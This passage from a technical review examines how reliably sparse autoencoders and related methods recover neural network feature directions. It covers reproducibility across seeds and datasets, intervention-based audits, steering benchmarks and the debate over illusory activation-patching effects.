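The test is also insensitive to smaller errors. About 90% of the cosines exceeded 0.7 with or without the filter-signal orthogonality loss in training, and the loss mainly made their distribution more bell-shaped. In the synthetic experiment, omitting this loss had raised the error of the readings fivefold. The faulty filter from that experiment, which reads a₁ + 0.09 b, had a signal vector proportional to s₁ + 0.44 d. Under the same assumption about the pixels, its dreaming direction is s₁ + 0.09 d. The cosine between the two is 0.96, so such an error can escape detection.

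A threshold of 0.7 makes the test even more lenient, since it allows an angle of 45 degrees. If the dreaming direction were exactly s₁, a signal vector made of equal parts of s₁ and an unrelated, orthogonal feature would pass. Random directions in these layers would almost never reach 0.7, but they are too weak a baseline when both vectors depend on the same filter. A better baseline would be the cosine between the dreaming direction and the filter w. If it is about as high as the cosine with ŝ, the result may mean only that w and ŝ are similar.

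The choice of pairs probably favoured the method as well. Of the full method's detectors, 364 of 448 in ResNet18 matched a human label and were eligible, but only 200 of 1,120 in EfficientNet, so the EfficientNet result is weak evidence about the other 920. The images came from each detector's most confident predictions, where the concept is likely to be clearest. Doumanoglou and colleagues limited the number of pairs and images because the optimisation takes a lot of computing time.

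### Training again with another seed

If the activations determine a sparse autoencoder's features, two autoencoders that start from different random values should learn the same latents, though in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the two autoencoders' encoder vectors one to one, then did the same for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7, and only 42% of the latents met this criterion.

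Training autoencoders with more seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no match in any of the other eight autoencoders. Two autoencoders with 131,072 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. In Pythia, the overlap was smaller when the autoencoders had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it grew with longer training.

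Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal texts, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The latent matched with it in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.27. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the first latent.

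Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list all the features the model uses. This conclusion is fair for the set of latents as a whole, though it doesn't imply that every unshared latent is wrong.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. They counted a decoder vector as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a vector reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. The average is higher than the 42% for Pythia, perhaps partly because this test ignores the encoder vectors, but the models and layers also differ.

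Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents activated less often and tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows that real features can fail to reproduce. The researchers placed 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 spread over the whole space and 20 confined to a single plane. In nearly every run, TopK autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and many matched the true features poorly. Each run found the plane but divided it differently. In GPT-2, the unstable decoder vectors also concentrated in a subspace that was similar from run to run, but its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's. Gerasimov and colleagues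 don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents largely disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one in a case where interpretability scores may not.

### Less data and different data

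Runs can also differ in how much data they use. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem about two autoencoders, one trained on N activations and the other on a random fraction q of them. Let D₁ and D_q be the matrices of their decoder vectors, scaled to length 1. The distance between the two sets is

d = min over P of ‖D_q − D₁P‖,

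where P can be any reordering of the latents. The encoder vectors have a distance of the same form. For any fixed q, both distances approach zero as N grows, provided that four conditions hold:

- Both runs have the same expected loss.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All solutions with the lowest expected loss have the same encoder and decoder vectors, apart from their order.

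The proof is that both runs approach the minimum of the same loss, and the last condition allows only one set of directions at that minimum. This condition is strong because it assumes uniqueness, which depends on the data, as earlier sections showed. Even where it holds, the theorem shows only that the runs agree with each other, and the directions that minimise the loss may differ from the network's own.

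Ghosh and colleagues then compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Like Paulo and Belrose, they matched the encoder and decoder vectors separately. The following results are for Gemma-2-2B. The third column gives the share of latents that had the same partner in both matchings, and the last column gives the share that also had both cosines above 0.7.

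| Autoencoder | Tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Many of the smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Reproducible directions thus required much larger runs than good reconstruction did, which fits the synthetic results in the previous section.

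The figures for "same partner" are harder to interpret. At 5 million tokens, the matched decoder vectors of the BatchTopK autoencoder had an average cosine of only 0.45 (an angle of 63 degrees), yet two thirds of the latents had a consistent partner. One possible reason is that the runs began with the same random values. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples, the latent has the same number in both runs (2,782 and 1,507). Latents have no natural order and there are thousands of them, so this would be very unlikely if the starting values were different. With a common start, two latents could match partly because neither had moved far from where it began. At 5 million tokens, latent 2,782 responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code.

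Changing the kind of training text is a different test, because it also changes which features occur together. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma-2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared one with an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on general text, again matching encoder and decoder vectors separately. Most latents with closely matching decoder vectors also had closely matching encoder vectors, but a smaller group matched different latents in the two comparisons. This suggests that when two autoencoders learn similar decoder directions for a feature, they usually learn similar encoder directions too, though the paper reports the result only in a scatter plot and a few sentences, without percentages. Unmatched latents are hard to interpret here, because an autoencoder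 trained on medical text is unlikely to learn features that rarely occur in it.

### Errors that every run repeats

Suppose that two runs learn unit vectors u and v for the same feature. Each has a cosine of c with a common direction m, and their remaining errors are independent. Independent errors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal, so

u · v ≈ c².

A cosine of 0.7 between runs therefore means each vector has a cosine of about 0.84 with m. It gives no information about the angle between m and the true direction s, because m includes any error that all the runs share.

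Sparse autoencoders are prone to such mistakes because some of these mistakes lower the loss. In the earlier feature absorption example, one latent's decoder vector was p + c instead of c, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. The vectors from all runs that find this solution will match perfectly. The mixtures that autoencoders learn when their L0 is too low also reduce the loss, so other runs can repeat them.

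The most reproducible type of autoencoder isn't obviously the most faithful. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the latents in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK at about the same sparsity. But the L1 penalty also shrinks readings and favours absorption. On synthetic data, TopK recovered the true features far better than the other architectures that Korznikov and colleagues tried, although they did not include an L1 autoencoder.

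Agreement between two estimates is stronger evidence when they don't share the suspected error. Retraining with another seed is a good check for errors caused by the starting values, but it leaves the data and the loss unchanged. Using different text can expose directions that mix features because they co-occur. A method with a different loss, or an estimate from labels, can expose errors that the reconstruction loss favours. The watermark's cosine of 0.99 is therefore better evidence for a direction than the same cosine between two seeds would be, even though it comes from a toy setting.

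### Making runs agree

The easiest way to make runs agree is to give them the same starting point. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Another group had matched latents between Gemma Scope autoencoders for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

Researchers have also tried to make autoencoders stable by design. Gerasimov and colleagues list several attempts, including training on text generated by the model itself, putting the latents in a fixed order of importance, and assigning target activation frequencies to groups of latents. Archetypal autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and others proposed in 2025 for large vision models, anchor each decoder vector to archetypes derived from the data. These anchors reduce the role of chance in training and should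 keep the learned directions close to activations that really occur. But two runs with the same anchors will agree partly because of the anchors. If boats nearly always appear on water, an archetype for "boat" may well contain some "water", and every run would then learn the same mixture.

Gerasimov and colleagues used several trained autoencoders to build a more stable one. They pooled the decoder vectors, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new autoencoder with the vectors that had reappeared most often across runs, and trained it briefly. This autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its stability is no further evidence that the vectors are correct, because the researchers selected vectors that reappeared. The brief training also made some of the vectors less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions can help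 with reconstruction.

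## Testing pairs by intervention

The cosine similarity between a decoder vector and a feature's encoding direction tests only what a latent writes. Raising the latent's threshold until it never activates would leave the cosine unchanged. To find out whether a pair works, researchers have to present activations that contain the feature, intervene, and observe the effect.

### Three tests of a matched latent

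Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran such tests on a toy network of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, then tries to restore them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. The features differ in importance, and the trained network represented the 22 most important well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and audited two of them, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13.

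The audit matches each feature to the latent whose decoder vector has the highest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. A feature counts as recovered if this cosine is at least 0.90. Three tests follow:

- Fired fraction: the share of activations containing the feature on which the matched latent is active.
- Ablation specificity: present the feature alone, set the latent to zero and run the rest of the network. Divide the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
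- Steering specificity: present inputs without the feature and force the latent to a fixed value. Divide the rise in the feature's output by the average change in the others.

A specificity of 100 means that the intervention changes the intended output 100 times as much as the others, and a specificity of 1 means that it changes the intended output no more than the others. Ablation depends on the encoder, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Steering bypasses the encoder, so it tests only what the latent writes. A latent can therefore read badly but write well, or the reverse.

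### Matches that never become active

Bal ran the audit twice, the second time with software settings that make the results exactly repeatable. The second run gave these results for the 22 well-represented features:

| | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered features | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never activates | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of these silent matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
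| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

The medians also include a few recovered features from among the ten that the network had dropped. Most matches worked well, especially in the good autoencoder. Among latents that activated, higher cosine similarity went with higher ablation specificity, with a correlation of 0.86 in the good autoencoder and 0.47 in the poor one. Cosine similarity was therefore less informative for the poor autoencoder, which needed checking more.

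The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77% for the poor autoencoder. This comes from the first run, where 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated. It is not a share of recovered features, because each feature was matched to its closest latent, however distant, and only one of the 17 matches passed the cosine threshold.

The two runs also differ more than Bal suggests in saying that the counts changed while the qualitative finding held. In the first experiments, autoencoders with k = 13 recovered 11% of the features on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between seeds. In the second run, the average was 82%. The two poor autoencoders are hardly comparable, and each audit covers a single training run.

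### One latent for two opposite features

All five silent matches in the table occur because the toy network stores some features as antipodal pairs, which point in almost exactly opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. Storing features this way saves a dimension and does little harm if the two features rarely occur together.

Suppose features 1 and 8 are such a pair, with directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A latent that reads and writes along (1, 0) has the value 1 when feature 1 is present at strength 1. When feature 8 is present instead, the reading is −1, which the autoencoder replaces with zero. The latent therefore never responds to feature 8, even though its decoder vector has an absolute cosine of 1 with that feature's direction.

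The same latent can still steer feature 8, because forcing its value to −1 writes −1 × (1, 0), which is one unit of feature 8. In the good autoencoder, the latent matched to both features was active on every input containing feature 1 and on none containing feature 8, yet steering it in the negative direction raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. Across the five pairs, steering specificities for the undetected features ranged from 143 to 310, while every ablation specificity was zero. The encoder can't produce a negative value, so this kind of steering tests the line on which the decoder vector lies but gives little evidence about what the latent does in normal operation.

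Bal concludes that these features can be steered but not monitored through the same latent. That is correct for the matched latent, but the autoencoder as a whole probably does detect them. If the autoencoder ignored a feature present in 5% of inputs, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a direction of length 1, the mean squared error would rise by 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.017. The total error at this setting was only about 0.011, so one or more other latents must reconstruct feature 8. The matching rule could easily miss such a latent, since it would choose one pointing the opposite way with an absolute cosine of 0.9997 over one pointing the right way with a cosine of 0.999.

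A signed cosine would have excluded all five silent matches, so they mainly show that the sign should not be ignored. Latents that point the right way and still stay silent are stronger evidence that geometry is not enough. Bal found one borderline case, a feature with a cosine of 0.924 whose latent's activation was repeatedly too small to be among the k that are kept. When the same code ran on Windows and Linux, the feature counted as recovered but silent only on Windows, because of rounding differences. Feature absorption, described earlier, is a better documented cause of silent latents in language models.

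### A first audit of GPT-2

Bal also applied the tests to a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. The reference directions were differences of means for 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, each computed from eight sentences about the concept and eight that were not. Because these references are rough, Bal lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and for one of them the matched latent never activated.

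One in seven is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 58%. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that responds to "telescope" in the middle of a sentence could be counted as inactive. The median ablation specificity of the seven matches was 1.6, so removing a latent typically affected its own concept little more than the others.

The many failed matches may be more informative. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The cosines had absolute values between 0.30 and 0.70, and some were negative. Bal suggests that the autoencoder may not have enough separate directions for these concepts, but adds that the reference directions could be the cause. The second explanation is quite plausible, because there were only 16 sentences per concept.

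### How strongly a direction sways the output

An intervention can also show how much a direction matters to the network's predictions. Doumanoglou and colleagues measure this with a concept sensitivity test called RCAV. They add a multiple of the direction to an image's activations and check whether the probability of a given class rises or falls. Repeating this for many images gives a score from −1 (the probability always falls) to 1 (it always rises). If the probability rises for 80% of the images and falls for the rest, the score is 0.6. They compare the score with those of random directions to test whether it is statistically significant.

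The influence of a set of directions is the mean absolute value of these scores over all directions and classes. The comparison of EDDP with principal component analysis (PCA) in ResNet18, mentioned earlier, also covered non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and four other networks. The following results are for sets with seven eighths as many directions as the layer has dimensions. Precision measures how reliably the directions detect labelled concepts.

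| Network | PCA: precision | PCA: influence | NMF: precision | NMF: influence | EDDP-C: precision | EDDP-C: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.95 | – | – | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

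NMF can't handle EfficientNet's negative activations. In ResNet18, the order by influence is the reverse of the order by precision. The differences are small in most of the other networks, and in VGG16, EDDP's directions have the most influence.

Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions mix several concepts and therefore affect many classes, whereas a purer concept affects only a few. This explanation doesn't fit the test well, because the test counts only whether a probability rises or falls, not by how much. Suppose a direction raises the network's score for "bedroom" and leaves all other scores unchanged. The probabilities must add up to 1, so "bedroom" becomes more likely in every image and every other class becomes less likely. The direction therefore has the highest possible influence, 1, even though it changes only one class's score.

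A meaningless direction can also have a high influence. In ResNet18, only averaging over the patches and one linear layer follow the last convolutional layer, so adding a fixed vector to every patch changes each class's logit by about the same amount in every image. If the step is very large, the class with the biggest gain takes almost all the probability in every image and nearly all other classes lose probability, so the influence is close to 1 for any direction. If the step is tiny and the network is nearly certain of its predictions, which are spread evenly over the classes, a class's probability rises only in images whose predicted class has a smaller logit gain. The scores then run evenly from −1 to 1, and their average absolute value is 0.5. The chance level is therefore well above zero, and the averages in the table aren't corrected for it.

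The researchers also compared EDDP's signal vectors with pattern vectors computed from labels for the same concepts in ResNet18. In 34% of the combinations of concept and class, the pattern vector had more influence than every signal vector with the same label. The researchers take a share below 50% as a sign that the signal vectors have more influence. But labels had 1.5 signal vectors on average, so equal influence would give a share between 40 and 50%. The signal vectors' advantage is real but smaller than the comparison with 50% suggests.

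Even a perfect measure of influence wouldn't show that a direction is faithful, since the wrong "seaside" direction in the earlier example had more influence than either correct one. The watermark correction was better evidence because it had a known correct result.

### Latents that detect and latents that steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests reading and writing separately in language models. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. In the detection test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the method has to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the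 harmonic mean of these ratings, so a very low rating on any of them makes the score low.

Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either test. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. The latents' directions may still be right, because the benchmark chose latents by their automatically written descriptions, and a wrong description would lower the scores of a correct latent.

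Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the choice of latents was the main problem. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder vector would promote most if the model converted it directly into word scores. They then calculate two numbers:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly which are also among these 20.
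- The output score is the increase in the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens when the researchers strongly activate the latent after the words "In my experience,". The calculation also gives some weight to the token's rank.

In samples of 100 latents per layer from two Gemma-2 models, high input scores occurred mostly in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. A layer 8 latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A layer 22 latent that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the layer 22 latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, while steering strongly with the layer 8 latent made the model repeat "school".

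These two scores do not test whether the encoder and decoder vectors are faithful. The "hair" latent has an input score of zero because the words that activate it differ from the word it promotes, but it may still be very good at detecting that "hair" should come next. The "primary" latent may also write its feature correctly. After the intervention, the model continued as though the previous word had been "primary", which is the right effect for a feature that represents the current word. A latent with a low output score works poorly for inserting its promoted words into a text, but it can still be faithful.

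The output score is useful for choosing latents to steer with. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma-2 model and left out latents with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (a method of fine-tuning) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder latents, original *AxBench* result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
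| Autoencoder latents, repeated without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder latents, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly threefold, but that figure compares the last row with the original result. The selection raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and by 21% in layer 31 compared with their own repetition. They attribute the higher scores in their repetition to different instructions or an unstable rating model. The selection also removes the concepts whose latents steer badly, whereas the other methods' averages include every concept.

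In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels, using the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball", removed those with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Latents chosen only by how well they matched a tag also often steered towards that topic, so reading and writing can agree when the labels are good. But keeping the best 50 again favours the autoencoder, because a user who wants a particular concept can't choose an easier one.

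*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for several tasks and steering methods, the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents whose directions resembled a trained probe's steered about equally well, even if they ranked lower by correlation.

### Effects through normally inactive directions

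A successful intervention can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another input. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they change the activation h to

h + (v · (h′ − h)) v,

where h′ is the activation for the other input. This formula uses v both to read the difference and to write it.

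Their example is a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the information on. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives:

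| Patch | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The third patch has exactly the desired effect on the output, although it doesn't change the only unit that normally carries the information to the output. It reads the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the network uses the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

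Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer so that patching along it between sentences with the names in a different order would make the model predict the wrong name. This patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers, patching reduced the preference by only 13%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

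In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions. They apply the check to (0, 0, 1), the supposedly correct direction in the toy network, and find that it keeps only 20% of its effect, so by this standard that direction is an illusion too. They also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because patching changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one prediction, so a single part can matter without changing the answer.

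The objection about the toy network is right, but the reply's 20% figure comes from patching along the shortened vector left after removing the ignored part of the direction. By the same calculation, the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. If the remaining vectors are rescaled to length 1, both become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that vector gives the full output of 5. So the check can't identify the illusory direction with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can swap the directions' roles.

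Part of the disagreement disappears if reading and writing have separate vectors. The toy network writes its input along s = (1, 0, 1) and reads it with w = (0, 2, 1). Patching with this pair gives

h + (w · (h′ − h)) s = (1, 0, 1) + 4 × (1, 0, 1) = (5, 0, 5),

which is exactly the activation that an input of 5 produces. Both disputed patches instead create activations that never occur in the network. Checking whether an intervention leads to a natural activation can therefore expose an error that the output hides. It mainly tests s, however. The filter (1, 0, 0) would give the same result, because on these data the first unit is as good a source of the input value as any other.

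Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general check that compares the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. They prove that if orthogonal parts sum to an activation, the effects of patching each part sum approximately to the effect of patching the whole. The sum is exact in the toy network, where the three directions in the table change the output by 4, 4 and −4, and the whole activation changes it by 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

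Training can find such parts. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used in GPT-2, trains a direction for its effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz used a common version of its loss to train a direction in the last activation of a small Qwen model. On film reviews, this direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation did. When they changed only the loss, so that it aimed for the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They found the same pattern across 14 models. A larger effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction is more faithful.

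Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder creates no such incentive, but a researcher who tries thousands of latents and keeps those with the largest effects could introduce a similar bias.
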